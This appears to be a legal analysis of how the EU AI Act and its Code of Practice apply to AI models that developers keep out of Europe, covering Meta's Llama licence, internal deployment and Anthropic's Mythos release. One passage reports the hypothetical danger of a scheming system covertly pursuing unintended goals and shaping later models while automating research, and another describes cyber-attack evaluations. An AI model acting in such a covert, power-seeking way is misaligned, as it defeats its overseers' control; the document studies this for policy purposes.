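Meta has used licence terms to keep some of its Llama models from European developers. Its September 2024 acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2 grants no rights in the multimodal models, which process images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. Meta applied the same restriction to Llama 4 in April 2025. Neither restriction applies to end users of a product that contains the model.

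Meta probably has not excluded the Union under paragraph 56, because its terms make an exception for end users. Meta clearly states who cannot take a licence, but an exclusion must also cover products intended for the Union, and Meta's terms allow those. If a company in Texas builds Llama 4 into a photo-search service and sells it in Germany, the model's provider is probably Meta, not the Texan company. Whether a company can take a licence also depends on where it has its headquarters, not where it uses the model, so an American company could run the model in its Berlin office.

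The terms are not unequivocal, because a Texan company could reasonably read the exception as permission to sell in Europe. Meta could reply that the exception only protects ordinary users from infringing the licence, but the terms would still allow the other reading.

The restriction also counts against any claim to the Act's exemptions for open-source models. The European Commission considers a licence free and open-source only if anyone interested can obtain the model without payment or other restrictions. Even identity checks must not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. Llama's licence also requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission, and the Commission lists limits based on the number of users among the terms that disqualify a licence.

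Keeping a model out of Europe can also leave a developer less time to comply. If Meta had placed Llama 4 on the EU market in April 2025, it would have had until August 2027, but if the model first reached the EU market in a customer's product in 2026, the duties would apply immediately.

### What the Code requires before and after release

The Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides it into ten commitments. The drafters wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

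A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company manages systemic risk across its models. The Framework sets tiers of risk, usually defined by what a model can do, and describes the safeguards for each tier. It also contains forecasts of when the company will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached. If a government has a say in whether the company releases a model, the Framework must explain how.

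Before placing a model on the market, the signatory carries out a full risk assessment. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The assessment always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report with the results and its reasons for going ahead.

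The Code of Practice also requires assessment outside this formal process. During development, signatories must run lighter tests at set points, such as when training reaches a certain amount or access is widened. After market placement, they must monitor the model and give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market. They must also let the evaluators test the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. If an incident or a new capability undermines the case that the risks are acceptable, signatories must repeat the full assessment.

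The Code sets these deadlines:

| Document or event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Framework | Four weeks after notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before market placement |
| AI Office's access to the Framework | Five business days after the company approves it |
| Model Report | Market placement, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and receives an interim report |
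| Updated Model Report | At least every six months for a company's most capable models on the market, with some exceptions |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Two days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | Five days |
| A person's death | Ten days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Fifteen days |

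The deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the signatory learns that its model was directly or indirectly involved, or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The signatory then updates its report at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The AI Office sees the Framework much earlier than the Model Report. If Alder signed the Code and planned from the start to sell in the EU in January, it would notify the Commission by 15 March and finish its Framework by 12 April. The AI Office would see it within days, while the model was still in training. But the Office might not receive the Model Report until January, four months after the American partners began using the model. Until then, it would know how Alder manages risk in general but might know little about what this model can do.

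### Staged access as a safeguard

Samwald and colleagues list staged access among examples of safety mitigations. A signatory to the Code of Practice can limit an API to vetted users, widen access gradually as it learns from monitoring, or hold back the weights at first. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it must take measures such as restricting or withholding the release until the risks are acceptable.

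This is sensible advice, but its effect on oversight depends on where the vetted users are. If Alder starts with ten companies in the United States and two in Germany, the model is on the EU market and the AI Office receives a full report. If all twelve are American, the same safeguard delays the report, perhaps indefinitely. The Code has no rule against choosing only early users outside the EU.

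The drafters probably had a different sequence in mind. In their example, a company widens access on the basis of "post-market monitoring", which they define as monitoring that begins when a model is placed on the market. The first vetted users are therefore already on the Union market. A developer that gives early access only to Americans can still describe this as a safeguard, but the Code's example gives it little support for leaving Europe out.

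### Who signed, and what a signature does

By August 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported Meta's refusal in July 2025.

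Signing the Code makes supervision easier for a company but doesn't prove that it complies. The European Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code and may reduce fines for those that do. Companies that haven't signed must explain their own measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and can expect more requests for information and access. Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the Code.

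### Models that a signatory does not offer in Europe

The European Commission says a person with authority to bind the company must sign the Code. The signature covers the company without naming a particular model. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code invites potential future providers to sign, so a company can sign before it sells any model in the EU. This leaves open whether the company's promises extend to a model it keeps in America.

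Several passages of the Code (Samwald et al.) favour a wide reading of which models it covers. The glossary defines "model" simply as a GPAI model with systemic risk. The Framework must take into account the models that a signatory is "developing, making available on the market, and/or using". Signatories also promise to continue developing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable, and to protect its weights throughout its lifecycle. The Code also calls for an interpretation that serves the purpose of reducing systemic risk, and excluding the most dangerous model would undermine that purpose.

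One argument for a narrower reading is that the Code exists to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55, which bind only companies that place a model on the EU market. Where the Code uses a term that the Act defines, the Act's definition prevails, so "the market" means the Union market. The Act's exclusion of models still in research also supports this reading, as do the deadlines for the full assessment and the Model Report, which depend on market placement. The other chapters are more explicit. The copyright commitments, as reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), concern models that signatories "place on the Union market".

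The commitments probably differ in which models they cover. A signatory should include an American-only model in its Framework, because the Framework describes how the whole company manages risk and would do so poorly if it left out the company's most capable model. The signatory doesn't have to send the AI Office a Model Report on that model until it places the model on the market. It is least clear whether the duty to report incidents applies. If thieves stole the model's weights, the signatory would have five days to report the theft under the wide reading and no duty to report it under the narrow one.

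If a signatory sells a restricted version of the same model in Europe, however, its risk assessment must also cover the unrestricted American version. This follows from the Commission's view of the lifecycle and from the Code's glossary, which for risk assessment counts all versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safeguards.

The AI Office can also learn about an American-only model from reports on the models that a signatory does sell in Europe. Each Model Report must describe in general terms how more advanced models may differ from the company's current ones and what new safeguards the company plans for them. It must also explain whether the company uses the model to develop or test others. A company may redact a Model Report only where national security laws that apply to it require this, which for an American developer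 could mean US law.

The wide reading would still be difficult to enforce. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act, but not for breaking the Code alone, which is voluntary. If the Act imposes no duty for an American-only model, a signatory that leaves the model out of its Framework could lose the AI Office's trust and the benefits of signing, but could not be fined. The Commission could use the Code as leverage, however, as it did with Anthropic in 2026.

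## 2025 to May 2026: the dispute over models used only inside the company

A developer can also withhold a model from all customers and use it only for its own work. The AI Act has no provision written for internal deployment, so the developer's duties depend on how lawyers read clauses meant for other situations. Those duties were still unsettled in May 2026.

### Why internal use became a policy concern

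In April 2025 Charlotte Stix and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies would have growing reasons to keep their best systems to themselves. A system that could do the work of researchers, an AI company's scarcest workers, would speed up the development of its successor, while a public release would mostly help competitors catch up.

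Stix and colleagues concentrate on two dangers. A scheming system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, could gain resources and shape later models while it automates research. A company that pulled far ahead unnoticed could also gather enough power to disrupt democratic institutions. Both dangers are hypothetical, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that there is no public evidence of what permissions companies give their internal systems. A less speculative concern is that a company has weaker commercial reasons to make a system safe for its own staff than for paying customers.

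Little evidence exists on how long companies use models before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech generator, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024, after using the prototype for safety research. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

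Pistillo adds newer cases, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. He also cites a May 2026 estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. This evidence shows that companies regularly use a model for real work for a period before any customer has it, but it doesn't show that they have stopped releasing their best models, as Stix and colleagues feared they might.

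### Systems that a developer's own staff use

Pistillo, a co-author of the Apollo report, published his analysis of the AI Act in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026 for the Cambridge Commentary, a scholarly work on the Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), contributors set out the strongest arguments on each side and state which reading they favour. Pistillo thinks the Act can cover most internal deployment in the EU.

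His best argument rests on the definition of putting into service, which includes the supply of an AI system "for own use in the Union". Those words would have no purpose if a company couldn't supply a system to itself. The definition also requires that the use match the system's intended purpose, and a developer that builds a tool for its own staff plainly intends them to use it.

Suppose Alder opens a Dublin office and its engineers there start using an internal coding tool. Alder has probably put the tool into service in the Union, even if the tool runs on American servers. This is easier to argue if Alder employs the engineers through a separate Irish company, because one legal person is then supplying another. The argument fails if everyone who uses the tool works in California, because Alder's own use is then outside the Union. Having a Dublin office whose staff have no access to the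 tool doesn't change that.

Pistillo also considers a wide reading of "placing on the market", which would apply to both systems and models. The Act requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and the EU's 2023 deforestation regulation defines that phrase to include use in a trader's own business. The Commission's guidelines also give certain internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. Pistillo doubts this reading. It would leave almost no difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service, and few people would say that a tool that never leaves the company is on the market. It also would not cover a developer that has nobody in Europe, because the supply must still be for use on the Union market.

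The Act also covers deployers in the Union, and Pistillo suggests that a foreign developer's technical staff in Europe might count as deployers. That is doubtful, because employees use a system under their employer's authority, not their own, but the employer may qualify through its European establishment. Classifying either as a deployer would have little effect, because a deployer has no duty to evaluate the model inside the system it uses.

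Only the argument based on the output clause, Article 2(1)(c), could work when nobody in Europe has access to the system. Pistillo's example depends on European staff who receive the results. A developer with no European staff might also come under the clause if, for example, it sent an internal system's analysis to a contractor in Poland who relied on it, but the model would still fall outside the Act.

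### From the system to the model

If the Act covered only the system, little would change for a coding tool, which is not normally high-risk. The systemic-risk duties apply only if the Act also covers the model, and the only activity Article 2(1)(a) mentions for models is placing them on the market. On a quick reading, that excludes models used only inside the company.

Pistillo answers with the EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, and his argument has four steps:

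1. Companies mostly use general-purpose models internally, often the most capable ones they have.
2. To do useful work, a model needs tools and access to data, which make it part of an AI system.
3. When the developer makes that system available to its staff in the Union, it puts the system into service.
4. Under Recital 97, a model that a provider builds into its own system counts as placed on the market once the provider puts the system into service.

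The European Commission's help desk lends some support to the second step. It explains that an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface. Kwon and Casper reason the same way and conclude that the Act would cover most general-purpose models in operational use inside a company. A model that nobody has built into a working system would remain outside the Act until release.

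The fourth step is the weakest because it rests on a recital. Pistillo relies on *Casa Fleischhandels*, a 1989 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, which allows a recital to help interpret a legal rule. Yet he rejects a generous reading of Recital 109, which appears to exempt anyone who merely uses a model for scientific research, because he argues that this reading conflicts with Article 2(6). An opponent could use the same reasoning against his reliance on Recital 97.

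A fair reply is that Recital 109, read generously, would remove a condition that the article expressly contains, while Recital 97 explains what legislators took "placing on the market" to include. Articles 2(6) and 2(8) also refer to models that someone has put into service, so the drafters were familiar with the idea. Pistillo adds that excluding internal general-purpose models would be odd, since the Act would cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones. He concedes in a note that this might fit the lighter regime that legislators chose for general-purpose models.

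On balance, the argument should succeed where a developer's European staff use the model through a working system. It does not apply to a developer without such staff, because no one has put the system into service in the Union.

### The exception for internal processes

Recital 97 also exempts a company from the duties for models when it uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential for offering a product or service to others, and the use does not affect people's rights. This exemption supports Pistillo's argument, because legislators would not have needed it if internal use could never bring a model under the Act.

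Both conditions are open to argument. If Alder's Dublin staff use a model to summarise their meetings, the exception applies. If they use it to rank job applicants or analyse customers' private messages, it doesn't, because the use affects people's rights. If Alder's engineers could no longer keep its paid service running without the model that maintains the code, that model is probably essential to the service.

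Research on the next model is the hardest case. Alder can sell its current products without that research, so it looks inessential today. But if the current model designs most of its successor, next year's product will depend on that research. A court could reasonably decide either way, and the answer matters because Stix and colleagues worry most about automated research.

The next sentence of the recital may settle the matter for the most capable models. It provides that general-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Because this sentence comes straight after the exception, it most naturally means that the exception is not available for these models. Pistillo does not rely on it, but it strengthens his conclusion. A developer could answer that "relevant" obligations are only those that already apply, so that the sentence adds nothing, but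 that reading makes "always" almost meaningless. The sentence still can't extend the Act to a model that is used only in California, because Article 2 requires a link to the Union.

### What counts as research

The main arguments against covering internal deployment rest on the EU AI Act's research exclusions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models, and their output, if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which someone "specifically developed" them and put them into service. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The Digital Omnibus left both exclusions unchanged in the amended text of *Article 2*.

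Pistillo argues that the words "specifically" and "sole" limit the scientific research exemption to models built for science and used for nothing else. On this reading, a general-purpose model that also drafts contracts for the legal department does not qualify, even if the developer says that everything its researchers do with the model is scientific research. Recital 25 also keeps other systems subject to the Act when people use them for research, and it exempts product-oriented research only until the resulting system or model goes into use.

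Since the Act doesn't define scientific research, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals. REACH treats work as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Work to develop a product or scale up its production is a separate category. He takes two tests from this, the scale of the research and its purpose.

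He thinks two kinds of AI research pass both tests. In one, researchers deliberately train a model to misbehave so they can study the behaviour under controlled conditions. In the other, mechanistic interpretability, they train models so they can work out how the internal computations produce the results. Research into using computer chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

Pistillo admits that the comparison has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale. Scientific research has a broad meaning in the EU's data protection regulation, covering technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is also hard to judge when a general discovery may end up in the next commercial model. The most difficult example is an automated researcher that a company trains only to do AI research. If its purpose is to produce better models for sale, Pistillo's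 test would put it on the product side, but a court that followed the data protection regulation might exempt it.

Pistillo reads the exclusion in Article 2(8) as covering work on a system or model only until internal deployment begins, so it does not cover work that staff later do with it. That is persuasive for systems, but for models it assumes that his argument from Recital 97 is correct. If internal use does not count as placing a model on the market, a developer can argue that the model is still in the period before release. The developer can also point to the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models still in research. Recital 97 limits this exception to models used solely for such work, so this second argument is weak once the sales department uses the model too.

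It is also unclear how much of the earlier work is exempt. In one summary of the analysis, Apollo Research placed pre-training and post-training outside the Act. In another, it gave only experimentation and planning as examples and wrote that such work does not "per se" trigger the Act. The second, more cautious wording fits better with the Commission's view that a provider's duties cover the whole lifecycle of a model intended for the market.

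Official guidance on the research exemption would help. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) lists the exemption's limits among the main uncertainties in the law, and Interoperable Europe reports that stakeholders have asked the Commission to clarify how the exemptions work in practice.

Pistillo concludes that the provisions complement each other. On his reading, the Act does not cover work before deployment, but it does cover a system once it is used internally in the EU, and a model once it is part of that system. Only systems and models built purely for science stay exempt. He calls the basic test a "clear-cut rule" at one point, which overstates what his analysis supports. Unlike the Act, California's law explicitly mentions internal use.

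The table shows how each argument fares for a developer based outside the EU.

| Argument | System that staff in the EU use | System, no staff or offices in the EU | Model that staff in the EU use | Model, no staff or offices in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting into service for own use | Probably covered | Not covered | Probably covered, through Recital 97 | Not covered |
| Wide reading of placing on the market | Possible but strained | Not covered | Possible but strained | Not covered |
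| Deployer in the Union | Company probably covered, with few duties | Not covered | No effect | No effect |
| Output used in the Union | Covered | Covered only if others use the output there | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Recital 97 on systemic risk | No effect | No effect | Probably removes the exception for internal processes | No effect |
| Article 2(6) | Exempt only if built and used solely for science | The same, if the output clause applies | Exempt only if built and used solely for science | Not needed |
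| Article 2(8) | Exempt until staff start using it | The same, if the output clause applies | Exempt until staff start using it, on Pistillo's reading | Not needed |

Even where the Act applies, the AI Office may not find out that it does. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs facts about a model to establish jurisdiction, but often can't demand those facts until it has jurisdiction. For Alder, jurisdiction would depend on whether anyone in Dublin can log in to an internal tool, which only Alder would know. The deployment date is also uncertain, since a model can pass gradually from experiments to daily work.

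### Partners who use the model for real work

A partner-only release falls between internal deployment and ordinary sale. Some researchers count a model as internal even if the company lets a few outside experts try it. But a bank that uses a model to find and repair flaws in its payment software is doing its own work with the model. Article 2(6) therefore does not apply, because research is no longer the model's sole purpose, even if the developer learns a great deal from the bank's reports.

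If the bank is in Frankfurt, Article 2(8)'s exemption for activity before release doesn't apply either, because supplying even one European partner for commercial use places the model on the market.

Article 2(8) exempts genuine testing before release, but its last sentence excludes testing in real-world conditions. Suppose Alder lends an unfinished version to a testing firm in Munich. The exemption applies while the firm runs the model on an isolated copy of a bank's network, but not if the firm then runs it against the bank's live systems. Losing the exemption does not by itself put the model on the market, but Alder would have to show that it had supplied the model only for a test. A related question arose in autumn 2026 about models that left their test environments.

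When all the partners are American, their use of the model for real work has less effect on Alder's position. The model is no longer used only for research, so it fits the Act's definition of a general-purpose model more easily. But it is still not on the Union market, so Alder's duties as a provider do not begin.

If Alder's engineers in Dublin use the same model through an internal coding tool, then on Pistillo's reading Alder has placed the model on the EU market, even though all its partners are in the United States. To avoid this, a developer would have to keep the model from its European employees as well.

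## April to September 2026: Mythos goes to American partners and Europe seeks access

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that build or defend widely used software. For the next five months the European Commission tried to secure European access to the model, at first with no legal power to demand it. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had any obligations to the EU for a model it had not offered there.

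### Who received the model

Anthropic's eleven launch partners for Project Glasswing were Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network supplier Cisco, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Agence France-Presse found no non-American companies in this early group, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*.

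Anthropic called the release a "gated research preview", but it set a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.) Partners could use the model through Anthropic's API or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free credits. The price and the four sales channels make it hard to argue that the release was only research. The free credits make no legal difference, because the law covers free supply too.

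Anthropic wanted defenders to have a head start. When it expanded the programme in June, it added that a general release would need safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing the model's cyber skills, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had them yet. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, but Anthropic described checking, disclosing and patching them as the bottleneck.

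### What the British institute measured

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, examined Mythos Preview before its release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports on long simulated attacks and on shorter exercises in which the model must break into a prepared target and retrieve a hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time in the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

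The main simulation, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network, from scouting it to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, which would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at Glasswing prices, too little to deter a serious criminal group.

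The simulated network was an easy target, however, because it had no active defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and AISI gave it access at the start. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

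AISI later received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The research group Epoch AI also distinguishes two versions of Mythos Preview, an early internal one and a much stronger one from April that went to the Glasswing partners. A regulator that tests a model only once may therefore have outdated results, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

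### Meetings without access

Commission officials met Anthropic on 15 April. Two days later Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman for digital affairs, confirmed talks about several models, including cyber models that were not yet available in the EU. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that, of eight national cybersecurity agencies whose officials spoke to the news outlet POLITICO, only Germany's BSI confirmed talks with Anthropic. The BSI had learned something about how Mythos worked but had not been able to test it.

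The Decoder attributes Britain's better position to AISI's £100 million in public funding, more than 100 technical staff and record of testing at least 16 models. The AI Office had more than 125 staff, but as recently as autumn 2025 it had struggled to fill key posts, partly because of rigid pay. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) quotes Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, who made a similar point and called the AI Office "an unknown quantity". It also reports that the White House opposed wider access on security grounds. Both explanations may be right, since AISI's record helps to explain why it got access first and American opposition helps to explain why others did not quickly follow.

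On 6 May the European Parliament's internal market committee held a hearing on the subject. Anthropic did not attend, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, told members that her office's analysis had found significant capabilities, although its talks with Anthropic had not led to access. The analysis must therefore have relied on what Anthropic and outside testers had disclosed.

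Other speakers were less alarmed than many members of the Parliament. Hans de Vries, a former member of the management board of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, said companies were already repairing their own software with less sophisticated models. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, wanted member states to finish implementing existing cybersecurity law. By one count, only 21 of the 27 had passed national rules under NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of essential services.

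A few days later, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in a letter from George Osborne, a former British finance minister who handles the company's relations with governments. The offer extended to the AI Office, national governments and businesses, and included briefings by OpenAI's engineers. By 11 May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic but still had no access to Mythos.

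OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to look more helpful than its competitor, but its offer weakens the argument that the EU had no institution fit to receive such a model. It also gave Europeans a chance to study similar abilities directly, since GPT-5.5 had done as well on The Last Ones as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested.

Euro-area finance ministers also pressed Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the European Central Bank called banks together to discuss the risks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. At the end of May, Commission officials flew to San Francisco to ask for access in person.

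### ENISA's wait

Over the following weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) first reported the offer on 1 June. Regnier welcomed it as important for getting a clear picture of the risks, but the parties had not agreed on conditions. They still had to settle whether ENISA would pay and, as heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports, how much of EU systems Anthropic could see when European bodies ran the model on them.

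A day after the news broke, Anthropic announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to around 200. Many of the new members ran power, water, health or communications services. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, named Samsung and NATO among the new members.

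On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners, but three days later it withdrew both because of a US order barring foreign nationals from using them. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that the order cut ENISA off while Cisco and the security company Dragos kept Mythos Preview. ENISA had probably lost an offer of access rather than a working account. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* gives no date for access and reports that an ENISA official confirmed after the San Francisco meeting that the agency did not yet have it.

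ENISA got Mythos 5 in September. On 10 September Regnier confirmed that the agency was testing it, as The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that negotiations with Anthropic over how extensively ENISA could use the model had lasted through the summer. The agency did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released to vetted organisations on 1 September. It already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

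### Did the Act apply in the spring?

Laura Caroli, an independent researcher who helped draft the AI Act, told POLITICO in April that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview on the EU market. Her explanation follows the natural reading of Article 2. The Decoder objected that some internal use also counts as placing a model on the market, but that argument would require evidence of how Anthropic's own staff in Europe used Mythos Preview.

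The law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* calls it unclear whether the Act would apply to a model that Europeans cannot access but that someone uses to hack computers in Europe. The doubt comes from the output clause, Article 2(1)(c). Read literally, the clause would count an attack program that the model writes in Texas and that runs on a server in Munich as output used in the Union. But the clause covers only AI systems, not models, so it would not oblige Anthropic to evaluate the model.

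CMS also suggests that Anthropic could rely on the Act's exclusion for testing before release. That exclusion is unlikely to cover Project Glasswing, because its members used the model to find and repair flaws in working software.

Regnier relied on the Code of Practice, which Anthropic had signed. RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* quotes him as saying signatories must assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". The wide reading of the Code, defensible at least for the Framework, gave the Commission a reason to ask questions. ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that the AI Office had been holding regular technical meetings with Anthropic under the Code since August 2025.

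But the Code did not entitle the Commission to use the model. Sioli, who was more cautious than Regnier, told the Parliament she hoped that if Anthropic released Mythos to the general public, it would have taken every precaution to keep its commitments.

Sioli also said that Anthropic would have to come under her office's jurisdiction in August to operate in the EU. That is true of the models Anthropic sells there, but not of an unrelated model it keeps out of Europe.

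In April and May, therefore, Mythos Preview was not on the EU market, and the Commission would have no power to compel access to a model until 2 August. Regnier acknowledged this lack of power when he promised that the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once the AI Office's powers began. The Commission could have designated Mythos Preview as a model with systemic risk without testing it. CMS thought this unlikely to be productive, and by mid-May the Commission had not done it.

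Earlier market entry would not have given the Commission a veto either. As Tech Policy Press pointed out in April, the Act requires high-risk systems to be assessed before sale but has no such requirement for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate such a model itself, and then decides whether to release it.

### Four recipients

The legal position depends on who received the model and where they used it.

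When JPMorganChase's engineers in New York use Mythos Preview to check the bank's code, Anthropic is not supplying the model for use on the EU market, even if the engineers repair a payment program that European customers rely on. Under the Commission's guidelines, the model would enter the EU market with the first European sale of a product containing it. Two of the partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products worldwide. Anthropic described its launch partners as using the model in their own defensive work, so there is no sign that any of them sold such a product in Europe.

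American partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft have large offices in Ireland, and their security teams work across borders. If Anthropic's contract allowed engineers in Dublin to log in, it supplied the model for use in the Union, and the model was placed on the market the day they got access. If a partner built an internal scanning tool on the model and opened it to Irish staff, the partner would be putting a system containing the model into service in the Union. Under the guidelines, the model would then count as placed on the market, and Anthropic would be the provider unless it had clearly excluded such use.

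Anthropic's announcements of Project Glasswing contain no territorial limit, but the contracts may. A partner with an Irish subsidiary can avoid triggering the EU's duties for models by having its American engineers scan the subsidiary's code and send over a report, because only the model's output then reaches Europe.

The simplest case is an EU firm. If Anthropic gives a bank in Frankfurt access to the model for work on the bank's own software, Anthropic places the model on the EU market, even if it chose the bank, checked the bank's security and gave the public no access.

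The June expansion may have included such a firm, but Anthropic did not name the countries in its announcement. NATO, which has its headquarters in Brussels, is a weaker example because the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes. Lawyers could dispute whether the exemption also covers the model inside such a system.

ENISA is an EU agency rather than a business, but the test is whether the supplier is acting commercially. Anthropic is a company offering its product to a professional user, and the Act's definition of a deployer expressly includes agencies. If ENISA uses Mythos 5 to look for flaws in EU institutions' networks, its position is much like the Frankfurt bank's.

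The answer is less clear if ENISA only examines the model. A developer could argue that lending a model to a public tester is no more a sale than a carmaker lending a car to a safety inspector. Product law's exception for prototypes would not help much, since Mythos 5 was a finished product that other customers were using. Neither side has published the terms, and Regnier said only that ENISA was "testing" the model. Briefings like those the BSI received do not count as supply.

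### When Mythos entered the Union market

These cases leave four possible dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What must be true for the model to enter the market then |
|---|---|---|
| From 7 April | The first partners start work | Anthropic let a partner use the model through staff or internal tools in the EU |
| From 2 June | About 150 more organisations join | At least one is an EU organisation that gained access for its own work |
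| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | Fable 5 was on offer in the EU and counts as the same model as Mythos 5 |
| By 10 September | ENISA receives Mythos 5 | The agency received it for use, not just for examination |

The most plausible date for Mythos 5 is 9 June. Fable 5 was available to Europeans, since BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the US order suspended their access. BDM calls Fable 5 the public version of the model, and CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) calls it a version with guardrails. According to the unofficial site mythos.one, Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to an older model, while Mythos 5 lifts some of those safeguards for trusted partners. The site is a weak source, but its account is consistent with the others.

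If that is how the two differ, they come from the same large training run and are one model under the Commission's guidelines. Selling Fable 5 in Europe would then have brought Mythos 5, the unrestricted version, under the Act too, even though no European firm outside the vetted group could use it. Anthropic would have had to include Mythos 5 in its risk assessment from 9 June. The withdrawal three days later would not change this, because a model is placed on the European market when it is first made available there.

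Anthropic would have a better defence if Fable 5 were a smaller model trained to imitate Mythos 5. Constantin does call the public version less powerful. The guidelines leave the status of such models open, and only Anthropic's training records could show whether Fable 5 is one.

It is harder to establish whether and when Mythos Preview entered the EU market, because Anthropic never meant to release it to the public and it is not publicly known whether it shares a training run with Mythos 5. If it does, it entered the market with Fable 5 at the latest. If not, it entered the market only if Anthropic supplied it to someone in the EU, which would most plausibly have happened after the expansion of 2 June. If a partner's Irish office had access in April, the model could have entered the market then, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

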